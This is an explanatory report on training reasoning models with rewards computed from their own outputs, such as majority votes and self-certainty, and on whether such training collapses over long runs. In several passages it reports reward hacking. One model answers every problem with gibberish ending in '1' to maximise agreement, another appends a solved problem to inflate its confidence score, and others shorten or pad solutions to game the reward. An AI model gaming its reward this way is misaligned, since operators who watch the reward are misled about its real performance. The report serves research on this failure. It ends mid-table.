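# Can reinforcement learning without correct answers stay stable over long training?

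## What it means to train a reasoning model without correct answers

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it gives an answer. Developers usually train the model first to predict text and then with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model attempts problems, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make highly rewarded attempts more likely. In mathematics, the reward normally comes from an answer key. Since 2025, several research groups have instead computed the reward from the model's own outputs, for instance from how often its attempts agree with one another. Accuracy usually rises at first. Researchers disagree about what happens as training continues, and most of their evidence comes from small open models working on mathematics.

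### One problem with an answer key

Suppose a model is asked, "How many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 4?" The correct answer is 10, but an easy mistake is to also count strings such as 013 and 004, which gives 15. The model attempts the problem eight times, with some randomness in its choice of words. Each attempt is called a rollout, and the eight together form a group. Three rollouts end in 10, four in 15 and one in 9.

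A ground-truth reward is 1 for a rollout whose final answer matches the key and 0 for any other, so three rollouts here earn 1 and five earn 0. The usual training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), converts these rewards into advantages, which measure how well each rollout did relative to its group. The formula, as *No Free Lunch* (2025) sets it out, is

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

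The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48. Each correct rollout therefore has an advantage of about +1.29, and each wrong one about −0.77.

GRPO then applies a rollout's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it. The update makes the tokens in the three correct solutions more probable and the tokens in the other five less probable. It does not distinguish a decisive step in a correct solution from a clumsy one. A clipping rule removes the incentive to change any token's probability too far in a single update. Many versions also include a KL penalty, a term in the loss that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, often the model before reinforcement learning. In one run with a 32-billion-parameter model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave this penalty a weight of 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest model every 400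 steps.

GRPO first appeared in the DeepSeekMath work. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), it is attractive because it needs no value model, the second network that an older algorithm, PPO, trains to predict rewards. GRPO uses the other rollouts in the group as the baseline instead. However, *VeriGate* (2026) points out that if all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

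### The same problem without the key

If nobody knows that the answer is 10, training can use a majority-vote reward, which gives 1 to each rollout whose final answer is the most common in its group and 0 to the rest. The most common answer in the example is 15, so it becomes the pseudo-label, the answer that training treats as correct. Four rollouts earn 1 and four earn 0, for advantages of +1 and −1. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged, but the update now makes the mistake more probable and the correct solutions less probable. If five of the eight rollouts had ended in 10, the majority-vote rewards would have matched the ground-truth rewards, and the update would have been the same.

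Reward accuracy is the share of internal rewards (those computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities) that agree with the ground-truth reward. In the example it is one in eight, because only the rollout ending in 9 earns the same reward, zero, under both schemes. Reward accuracy can be high even when the pseudo-label is wrong. If two rollouts had ended in 15 and the other six in six different wrong answers, the pseudo-label would have been wrong, but six of the eight rewards would have been right. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) therefore track pseudo-label accuracy separately in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*

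Other internal rewards use the model's probabilities and need no vote. At each position in a solution, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. It is the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. With three candidate tokens at equal probability, entropy is 1.10. With probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, it is 0.39, so low entropy means high confidence. Self-certainty is the average distance of the next-token distributions from a uniform one, so it rises with confidence. It is 0 for the first set of probabilities and 0.93 for the second. A training run can reward low entropy or high self-certainty, and GRPO standardizes those scores within the group just as it does with ones and zeros. Neither score uses the correct answer. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey, *Scaling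 Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that a completion can be highly probable under the model and still be wrong.

Majority votes and confidence scores also change as the model changes, whereas an answer key stays fixed. The key to the digit problem is 10 throughout training, but the update above makes the pseudo-label 15 somewhat more likely to win the next vote. This concentration of probability on answers the model already preferred is called sharpening. It helps when the preferred answer is right and does harm when it is wrong.

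### Why anyone would give up the key

The first reason to train without correct answers is the cost of producing them. A computer can compare an answer with a key for almost nothing, but somebody must first write the key, and Yang et al. note that every new problem needs its own answer, test or other target. He et al. add that reliable answers become harder to obtain as models match or surpass human specialists.

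A recent physics benchmark illustrates both difficulties. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research calculations, each of which would typically take a world expert up to about a day. Training sets for reinforcement learning often hold tens of thousands of problems, so writing that many questions of this kind could take lifetimes of expert work. The strongest system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems, but graders initially marked several of its correct answers as wrong, until the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. A training run that used those original answer keys for its reward would have penalized correct physics.

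The difficulty of frontier problems is a good argument against relying on human answer keys, but a weaker one for internal rewards. A problem too hard for the experts may also be too hard for the model, and then its most common answer may be wrong. An external check, such as running a program against tests, can replace the key without relying on the model's confidence, but many problems have no such check.

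### Two meanings of "long-horizon"

Papers in this field use "long-horizon" to mean either a long training run, counted in update steps or problems seen, or long reasoning on a single problem, counted in tokens. This report is mainly about long training runs, and whether a model can keep learning from internal rewards for thousands of steps without gradually becoming confident in wrong answers.

Training without correct answers can discourage a model from reasoning at length, and even a long training run is of little use for hard problems if the model stops working through them. During the ground-truth training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, average response length and performance rose together, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) recounts. Some internal rewards instead favor shorter responses, such as the probability of the whole solution, which is the product of its token probabilities. At 0.9 per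 token, a solution of 10 tokens has a probability of about 0.35 and one of 100 tokens about 0.00003, so the model can raise its reward by writing less. Self-certainty is an average rather than a product, yet Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, saw it cut solutions from about 990 tokens to about 100 when they used it alone on a 1.5-billion-parameter model.

### What counts as stable

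The simplest measure is true accuracy, the share of test problems with known answers that the model gets right. Retention is true accuracy at the end of a run divided by the best accuracy during it. A model that rises from 40% to 70% and finishes at 63% has a retention of 90%. Here, a run is stable if it improves on the starting model and retains most of its best accuracy over a stated length of training. The definition requires improvement because a model that learns nothing has perfect retention. Collapse is a large, lasting fall in true accuracy while the internal reward stays high or rises.

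Even good runs rarely finish at their peak, partly because scores fluctuate between checkpoints. When Joarder and colleagues trained models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters with ground-truth rewards for 340 steps, retention on two mathematics benchmarks was between 94.9% and 98.8%. Retention in that range under internal rewards is therefore as good as can be expected. But it describes only the steps that the researchers ran, so a run that stops just before it collapses will look stable.

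Without labels, an operator cannot compute true accuracy, retention or reward accuracy. The operator can still track the internal reward, entropy and response length, but these can mislead. In a majority-vote run by He and colleagues on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, the internal reward kept rising while reward accuracy and benchmark scores fell, so the run would have looked successful to anyone watching only the reward. Falling entropy is not a reliable sign of failure, because it also occurs during healthy improvement when a model is trained with an answer key. A sudden drop in response length is more suspicious, but some failures don't shorten responses. Researchers can diagnose collapse in these experiments only because they have the correct answers, which they keep out of the reward.

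### How long training lasts with the key

Training with correct answers also has trouble lasting, and a fair judgment of internal rewards has to take this into account. In *STARE*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, an open 7-billion-parameter model, for 5,000 steps with ground-truth rewards and no KL penalty. Under an improved version of GRPO, entropy fell almost to zero in the first 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, peaked at around step 1,000 and then levelled off. When the rollouts in a group are all alike, their rewards tend to be alike too, which leaves GRPO little to compare.

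Luo and colleagues propose a small fix. Whenever average entropy drops below 0.3, their method takes the least probable tenth of the tokens in better-than-average rollouts and multiplies their advantage by 1.1, which gives unusual but successful steps a little more weight. With this change, accuracy kept rising after step 1,000 and was highest at step 5,000, when the run ended. The method reached 44.2% on the 2024 problems, against 37.1% for the baseline, and 23.8% on the 2025 problems, against 17.7%.

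With a reliable answer key, a 7-billion-parameter model can improve for thousands of steps if something keeps its entropy up. Without that help, it plateaus much earlier, at step 1,000, but its performance does not collapse. An internal reward would meet a modest standard by matching that plateau, and a demanding one by sustaining improvement to step 5,000.

Step counts aren't directly comparable between runs, because a step has no fixed size. The 32-billion-parameter run in *DeepSeek-R1* used 32 problems with 16 rollouts each per step, while Luo and colleagues used 64 problems with 8 rollouts each. Both come to 512 rollouts per step, but the second run covers twice as many problems. For the runs that matter most here, the table multiplies steps by problems per step, counting a problem again each time it is reused.

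| Run | Reward | Problems × rollouts per step | Steps | Problems seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, 7B model | ground truth | 64 × 8 | 5,000 | 320,000 |
| He and colleagues, most stable settings | internal | 64 × 8 | about 1,000 | about 64,000 |
| Joarder and colleagues, 1.5B and 3B models | two internal rewards | 126 × 7 | 340 | 42,840 |

By step count the third run is about a third as long as the second. By problems seen it is two-thirds as long.

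### Two published answers

He and colleagues conclude that collapse under internal rewards is unavoidable in sustained training on large problem sets. Tuning delayed it, but even their most stable combination of settings failed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the training problems. They attribute the collapse to sharpening, since a reward that comes entirely from the model can only amplify what the model already prefers. They call this limitation fundamental in their conclusion, but when discussing the long training run they say only that the pattern may reflect a fundamental limitation.

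Joarder and colleagues are more hopeful. They combine rewards for agreement between answers and for self-certainty, add a penalty aimed at the few tokens that drive entropy down, and conclude that such a combination "can support stable long-horizon reasoning". They caution that their method resisted collapse over the horizons they tested but has not been shown to be immune to it, and that each result comes from a single run with one random seed.

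The two sets of measurements are compatible. The combined-reward runs used different training problems and ended before the point, in steps or in problems seen, at which He and colleagues' most stable run failed. Most also started from different models. Only one, which lasted 200 steps, used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the default model in He and colleagues' experiments. The disagreement is about whether, in a longer run, the second reward and the entropy penalty would remove the cause of collapse or only postpone it.

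## Rewarding the majority answer: TTRL and Self-Rewarded Training

In the spring of 2025, two research groups independently used majority voting as a reward for reinforcement learning. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained briefly on small sets of problems and saw large improvements. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained for longer on larger sets, and in some runs the improvements disappeared.

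### Training on the test questions

TTRL stands for test-time reinforcement learning. The model practises on the same problems that later make up its test, but never sees the answers. Each problem goes through four steps:

1. The model writes 64 solutions, with some randomness.
2. A program extracts the final answer from each solution, and the most common answer becomes the pseudo-label.
3. The program keeps 32 of the solutions and assigns their majority-vote rewards.
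4. GRPO updates the model.

When the same problem comes round again, the updated model votes afresh, so the pseudo-label can change.

Zuo and colleagues ran this procedure separately on four benchmarks: AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC (83 problems from an easier American competition), MATH-500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA-Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions). The table shows the percentage of correct solutions before and after training.

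| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
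| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

TTRL has produced large gains in mathematics, including in other researchers' tests. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026), which used TTRL as a baseline, found that it raised the average scores of six Qwen models by 5 to 22 points. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark, its scores on the others rose too, so it had not simply memorized answers to the problems it practised on. On MATH-500, its progress was close to that of a run that used the true answers as rewards.

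Some of the improvement on base models may be basic skill that ordinary fine-tuning also provides. The base model Qwen2.5-7B gained 20 points on MATH-500. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, applied TTRL to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. Its score rose from 77.2% to 81.0%, which is almost the same as the base model's final score.

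TTRL produced smaller gains on harder problems. Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each of MATH-500's five difficulty levels. Accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest level and by 17 on the hardest. Solutions also became much shorter, from about 2,340 tokens to 620 on the easiest level and from 1,750 to 990 on the hardest. Since accuracy rose at the same time, much of the removed text was probably rambling.

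These runs were short. Zuo and colleagues made 80 passes through AIME 2024, 30 through AMC and 10 through MATH-500, or between 2,400 and 5,000 problems per run. The most stable run by He and colleagues covered about 64,000 problems. Zuo and colleagues suggested that TTRL could enable "unbounded lifelong learning on large-scale datasets", but they had not tested this. The following year, Zuo co-authored the paper by He and colleagues that found collapse unavoidable on such datasets.

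### Why a wrong label can still give correct rewards

At the start of training on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answer was right for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to "lucky hits". A wrong answer should get a reward of 0, and it does whenever it differs from the majority answer, even if the majority answer is also wrong.

Suppose the pseudo-label is wrong. Let c be the share of rollouts with the correct answer and w the share that match the pseudo-label. The correct rollouts earn 0 when they should earn 1, and the matching rollouts earn 1 when they should earn 0. Every other reward is right, so

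reward accuracy = 1 − c − w.

In the digit problem, c was 3/8 and w was 4/8, which left a reward accuracy of 1/8. On AIME 2024, the model's answers were far more scattered, and the most common one made up only 16.6% of the total. Rewards are always correct when the pseudo-label is correct, so for overall reward accuracy to reach 92%, the 63% of problems with a wrong pseudo-label must have had a reward accuracy of about 87%.

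This figure overstates the quality of the training signal, because nearly all the correct rewards can be zeros for wrong answers while every reward of 1 goes to a mistake. In the version of the digit problem with two rollouts ending in 15 and six scattered wrong answers, six of the eight rewards are correct. But GRPO gives the two rollouts ending in 15 an advantage of +1.73 each and the other six −0.58 each, so the update makes 15 more probable. With an answer key, all eight rollouts would have earned 0, so the model would not have changed.

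Lucky hits also become rarer as training continues, because each time a wrong pseudo-label gains votes, w grows and reward accuracy on that problem falls. In Zuo and colleagues' AIME run, overall reward accuracy stayed above 75%, but the run ended after 2,400 problems.

### Self-Rewarded Training past its peak

Shafayat and colleagues' method, Self-Rewarded Training (SRT), uses the same majority-vote reward as TTRL, but they applied it mainly to ordinary training sets and tested the model on separate problems. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with 16 problems and 32 rollouts per step. They used RLOO instead of GRPO. RLOO compares each rollout's reward with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation.

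The Self-Rewarded Training (SRT) experiments used three training sets. DAPO has 17,398 mostly competition-level problems, MATH has 12,000 easier ones, and the third set has 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023. At its best, SRT roughly doubled the base model's average score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, whichever set it trained on. When trained on MATH or the old AIME problems, it matched the peak score of training with an answer key. When trained on DAPO, it reached about 75% of the final score of training with an answer key.

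The DAPO run peaked after 400 to 600 steps, or 6,400 to 9,600 problems, and then its accuracy fell sharply, while the ground-truth run kept improving. As accuracy fell, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the original model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, a little more than one pass through the data, the model responded to every problem with incoherent text followed by the answer 1.

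That final state earns the highest possible reward, because if every rollout for every problem ends in 1, the rollouts agree perfectly without the model doing any mathematics. This state also shows why low entropy is an unreliable warning sign. The model was certain of its final answer, but the text before the answer was close to random, so token-level entropy was very high.

The other two training sets give weaker evidence of stability than they first seem to. On MATH, accuracy also collapsed once training went beyond two passes, or about 24,000 problems. On the old AIME problems, Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse in ten passes, but those passes covered only about 9,200 problems, roughly where the DAPO run peaked. They repeated the experiments with a larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, which collapsed on DAPO, stayed stable on MATH and had mixed results on the old AIME problems.

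SRT did not collapse when Shafayat et al. trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, as in TTRL. The model's rollouts soon agreed on an answer to almost every problem, and accuracy stayed high. They suggest that the model reached agreement on each problem separately, and that learning then stopped because all rollouts for a problem received the same reward. With a large training set, the model keeps encountering problems on which its rollouts disagree, and giving every problem the same answer becomes an easy way to raise the reward. He et al. later tested the effect of dataset size directly and found the same contrast between small and large training sets.

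### Three attempts to prevent the collapse

Early stopping worked well in the DAPO run. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of the data, about 174 problems with known answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked. Accuracy on the other test sets peaked at nearly the same step, so stopping there sacrificed little accuracy. However, this method needs some correct answers, and it preserves the gains by ending training.

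A second remedy was to fix the pseudo-labels in advance. The base model voted once on every problem, and training used those stored answers throughout. The model could then no longer raise its reward by changing the majority answer, for example by answering 1 to every problem. This run stayed stable and performed about as well as SRT, so updating the votes brought little benefit in this comparison and made training less stable. That counts against one of Zuo and colleagues' explanations for why TTRL works, that the votes improve along with the model and so sustain its progress.

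Storing the votes does not always prevent collapse, though. He et al. generated eight solutions to each of 1,024 problems, calculated the rewards once, and then made 1,024 small updates on that same batch. The majority-vote reward reached its maximum, while accuracy on three test sets fell to zero. Shafayat et al. stored only the labels and kept sampling new solutions, which may explain why their run did better.

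The third remedy was to train on the easiest third of DAPO. Shafayat and colleagues selected these problems in two ways, by the base model's true accuracy and by the share of its answers that matched the majority, which requires no answer key. Neither version collapsed during three passes, and accuracy was comparable to ground-truth training on the full set. Three passes through a third of the data equal one full pass, about the length of the run that collapsed. But the reward quickly rose to about 0.9, which left little disagreement to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues acknowledge that collapse could still occur with more training.

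### What one update does to one problem

He and colleagues offer a mathematical account of why majority voting sharpens a model. Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, where β is the strength of the KL penalty. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one solution to another cannot improve the total. This requires the quantity

reward − β × log(new probability / reference probability)

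to be equal for all solutions. The new probability of a solution is therefore its reference probability times e^(reward/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities sum to 1.

A solution with the majority answer has a reward of 1, so the update multiplies its probability by e^(1/β) before rescaling. All other solutions have a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. If the majority answer has probability p before the update, its new probability is

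p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p).

An exact update multiplies the odds of the majority answer, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). If β = 1 and the majority answer starts with a probability of 0.40, one update raises its odds from 0.67 to 1.81 and its probability to 0.64. If the updated model becomes the reference for each further round, the probability rises to 0.83, then 0.93, then 0.97.

Suppose this majority answer is wrong and the correct answer starts with a probability of 0.30. The last column of the table gives the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains at least one correct solution.

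| Exact updates | Wrong majority answer | Correct answer | Chance of a correct solution in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 94% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 79% |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 51% |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 25% |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 10% |

The correct answer's probability falls at the same rate as that of every other minority answer. After four updates, the correct answer is missing from nine in ten groups, and no reward can reinforce it when it isn't sampled. If the answer that started at 0.40 had been correct, the same updates would have rapidly improved accuracy.

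### Where the sharpening theorem holds

He et al. extend this calculation to a whole training run in their Theorem 1. They assume that the majority answer never changes and that its probability rises with every update. They conclude that this probability converges to 1, with its distance from 1 multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round.

That rate is correct for exact updates whose reference moves to the latest model each round. In the example, the gap shrinks from 0.60 to 0.36, 0.17, 0.07 and 0.03. The ratio of each gap to the one before falls from 0.59 to 0.47, 0.41 and 0.38, approaching e^(−1), or about 0.37, so the gap closes more slowly at first than the final rate implies. An inequality in the proof is reversed on this point, but the error does not affect the limit.

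Real training takes smaller steps. If each update covers a fraction η of the distance to the exact solution, the long-run factor becomes 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)). With β = 1 and η = 0.1, the gap shrinks by only about 6% per round.

The stated assumptions don't guarantee that the probability converges to 1. It could rise from 0.40 to 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on without ever passing 0.50. In their appendix, He and colleagues make the stronger assumption that every update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the exact solution, which does guarantee convergence to 1.

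The choice of reference model also matters. If the KL penalty always compares the policy with the original model, the best policy is the result of a single exact update, and the majority answer in the example stops at 0.64. A fixed reference could therefore prevent complete sharpening, but only with a much stronger penalty than researchers normally use. Shafayat and colleagues set β to 0.001. At that strength, moving all the probability to an answer that began at 0.40 adds a penalty of 0.001 × ln(1/0.40), or about 0.0009, and raises the average reward by 0.60.

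He and colleagues also tested the prediction on four MATH-500 problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer's initial share ranged from 6.6% to 15.1% of the rollouts. That share rose at each of the first ten steps and reached at least 98.5% by step 50, and the majority answer never changed. Votes are less steady in their normal training runs, which use eight rollouts.

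Even so, sharpening on individual problems cannot explain collapse. If every problem settled on its initial majority answer, the final accuracy would equal that of the initial vote, which is usually higher than the accuracy of a single solution. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, accuracy would rise from 12.9% to about 37%. TTRL reached 40.2%, so sharpening could account for most of that gain. But on AMC, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B finished more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote score, and SRT on DAPO ended with the same answer to every problem. In both cases, training on some problems must have changed the model's answers to others, so an explanation has to consider many problems together.

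### How the correct answer disappears

Lin and colleagues followed individual problems through TTRL runs with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B, and found the pattern that the table above predicts. Overall, 44.5% of problems were solvable from the start and remained so. Accuracy fell on 21.6%, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved.

The damage varied by model. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. The Llama model's average score hid these losses. It rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so gains on problems the model could already solve some of the time must have outweighed them.

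Lin and colleagues then looked only at problems that the Llama model got worse at or never solved. Early in training, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes on these problems. By the final third, it won almost none. They call the early period, when the correct answer still appears often enough to recover, the "Correct-Answer Extinction Window". Some decline was inevitable because they chose problems with bad outcomes. Problems also rarely recovered once a wrong majority had formed, which is more informative than the decline itself.

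The flip rate, a proposed warning sign that needs no correct answers, is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. It rises early in training, while different answers compete for the majority, then drops as the model settles on one answer per problem. This drop comes before average accuracy visibly falls. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after it dropped. However, the flip rate also drops when a model settles on correct answers, so it can show when majority answers are becoming fixed but not whether they are right.

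The proposed remedy, TTRL-Guard, reduces rewards while the majority is unstable and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. It also skips some updates on problems where competition between answers has ended. Compared with plain TTRL, it raised the average score across four benchmarks from 24.1% to 29.2% for the Llama model, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B.

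Other researchers have changed how votes are turned into rewards. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticizes majority voting for discarding every answer except the winner, since a discarded answer may be correct. In *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), an answer must win a clear majority to earn a positive reward, and negative labels help rule out unlikely answers. These changes help most when the vote is close and less when a wrong answer wins easily. Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) call such an answer "false-popular" in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. They found that wrong majorities become much more common on harder benchmarks, and they give extra votes to solutions that pass a code-based check.

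### Why more votes do not fix a wrong majority

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of wrong pseudo-labels. A small sample may happen to favor an answer the model does not usually give, or the model's most probable answer may itself be wrong. Extra rollouts solve only the first problem.

If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 40% of the time, the correct answer wins a vote of 9 rollouts 27% of the time, but a vote of 33 rollouts only 12% of the time. More sampling therefore makes the wrong pseudo-label more consistent. In general, Wang and colleagues show that if the model's chance of being correct differs from one half by at least γ, a vote of m rollouts fails to select the model's more likely answer with probability at most e^(−2mγ²). Nobody can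 tell from the votes alone whether that answer is correct.

Their clearest failure is a run with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. The pseudo-labels were almost all wrong from the beginning. During training, the average share of rollouts that agreed with the majority climbed toward 100%, while accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The model had little accuracy to lose, but nothing in the rising agreement indicated a failure. All four methods they tried with this model on AIME 2025 collapsed, including their own.

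Small training sets, then, do not protect a model whose votes are nearly always wrong. Stronger models can last much longer. Wang and colleagues also made 80 passes through 1,351 multiple-choice mathematics questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, about 108,000 problems counting repeats, and reported the final score rather than the best one. With TTRL, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 72.4% to 76.1%, and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct from 55.2% to 65.9%. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct fell from 53.6% to 46.0% and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 10.9%, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct started at 43.5% and collapsed before the end. The two successful runs covered more problems than He and colleagues' most stable run, but they repeated a much smaller set. All the models were scored on the same questions they trained on.

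## Rewarding confidence: Intuitor and entropy minimization

Majority voting works only when software can compare final answers. It's simple to match two numbers, but two correct programs may share hardly any lines. In May 2025, several research groups tried rewards that avoid this comparison by scoring each solution on how confident the model was while writing it.

### Three ways to score confidence

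Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, turned self-certainty into a reward and named the method Intuitor. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the model gives each a probability p, the score at one position is

−(1/V) × the sum of log(V × p) over all tokens,

and a rollout's reward is the average over its positions.

Entropy minimization instead uses negative average entropy as the reward, so lower entropy earns more. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of this in language model post-training. RENT, from *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025), uses the same kind of reward. A third option uses only the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, either summed over the solution or averaged per token.

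Once a model is confident, becoming more confident raises self-certainty much more than it lowers entropy. In a vocabulary of two tokens, moving from probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.999 and 0.001 lowers entropy only from 0.06 to 0.01, but raises self-certainty from 1.61 to 2.76. The entropy reward can't exceed zero, but self-certainty grows without limit as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero, whether or not the likely token is right.

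### How cutting or padding a solution raises its score

This example uses the same two-token vocabulary, with solutions made up of routine steps and forks. At a routine step, the two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the model writes the more likely one. At a fork, which might be where the model either continues or goes back to check its work, both probabilities are 0.5. The careful solution below has eight routine steps and two forks, and the short one has four routine steps. The padded one is the careful solution followed by ten routine tokens of repetition.

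| Solution | Tokens | Self-certainty | Entropy reward | Average log-probability | Total log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0.41 | −0.40 | −0.22 | −2.23 |
| Short | 4 | 0.51 | −0.33 | −0.11 | −0.42 |
| Padded | 20 | 0.46 | −0.36 | −0.16 | −3.28 |

The short solution has the highest score in every column. Padding lowers the total log-probability, but it raises all three averages because the forks become a smaller share of the tokens. If these three rollouts formed a group, GRPO would make the careful one less probable whichever score it used.

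Zhao and colleagues saw both effects in practice. When they rewarded total log-probability on Qwen2.5-3B, length and accuracy fell rapidly. Rewarding average log-probability made Qwen2.5-1.5B write longer and longer solutions until training became unstable. That model already tended to repeat itself, and when they rewarded low entropy, it soon produced the same character over and over for every prompt.

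### The first results

Intuitor did much better. Zhao and colleagues used the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set to train with Intuitor and, for comparison, with GRPO using ground-truth rewards. The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH-500 and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems not used for training.

| Model | MATH-500: before | Intuitor | Ground truth | LiveCodeBench: before | Intuitor | Ground truth |
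|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9.0 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 0.0 | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 | 9.3 | 15.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 2.6 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 77.0 | 75.8 | 22.0 | 30.0 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 47.6 | 49.4 | 10.6 | 13.4 | 12.7 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 | 37.2 | 37.4 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

In mathematics, Intuitor performed almost as well as training with an answer key. In programming, it had a clear advantage on the two smallest models but not at 7 billion parameters. The jump from 9% to 53% is also less impressive than it looks, because Qwen2.5-1.5B initially answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

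RENT improved instruction-tuned models of several families and sizes on mathematics and science benchmarks. Here too, some of the biggest gains came from models that had started near zero because they struggled to follow instructions. Confidence in the last few tokens of a response correlated best with accuracy, which suggests that average confidence over the whole response includes a lot of noise.

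The Qwen runs with Intuitor lasted 58 steps of 128 problems or 117 steps of 64, about one pass through the data. Even these short runs needed careful settings. The original setup failed immediately on larger models, which solved the given problem and then started on an unrelated one. Zhao and colleagues fixed this with a simpler prompt, a lower learning rate and more rollouts per problem.

They also tested whether to update the scorer during training. When the original model scored every rollout, the model in training learned by about step 100 to append a solved problem to its answer, which raised the average confidence while accuracy collapsed. Scoring with the current model avoided this. Shafayat and colleagues found the opposite with votes, where storing the original model's labels made training more stable. Appending a solved problem can raise a confidence score without changing whether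 the answer matches a stored label.

### Gains that fade after 20 steps

A month later, *No Free Lunch* compared self-certainty, token entropy and average log-probability, again on MATH, with 128 problems and 8 rollouts per step. Its runs lasted 80 steps, or about 10,000 problems. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy in percent for two of the rewards.

| Model | Reward | Step 0 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
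|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | self-certainty | 52.4 | 58.3 | 52.6 | 49.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | entropy | 52.4 | 54.0 | collapsed | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | self-certainty | 58.7 | 62.1 | 57.1 | 56.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | entropy | 58.7 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 72.2 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | self-certainty | 59.1 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 51.8 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | entropy | 59.1 | 72.2 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 78.8 |
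| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | self-certainty | 53.2 | 63.0 | 64.6 | 65.6 | 67.0 |
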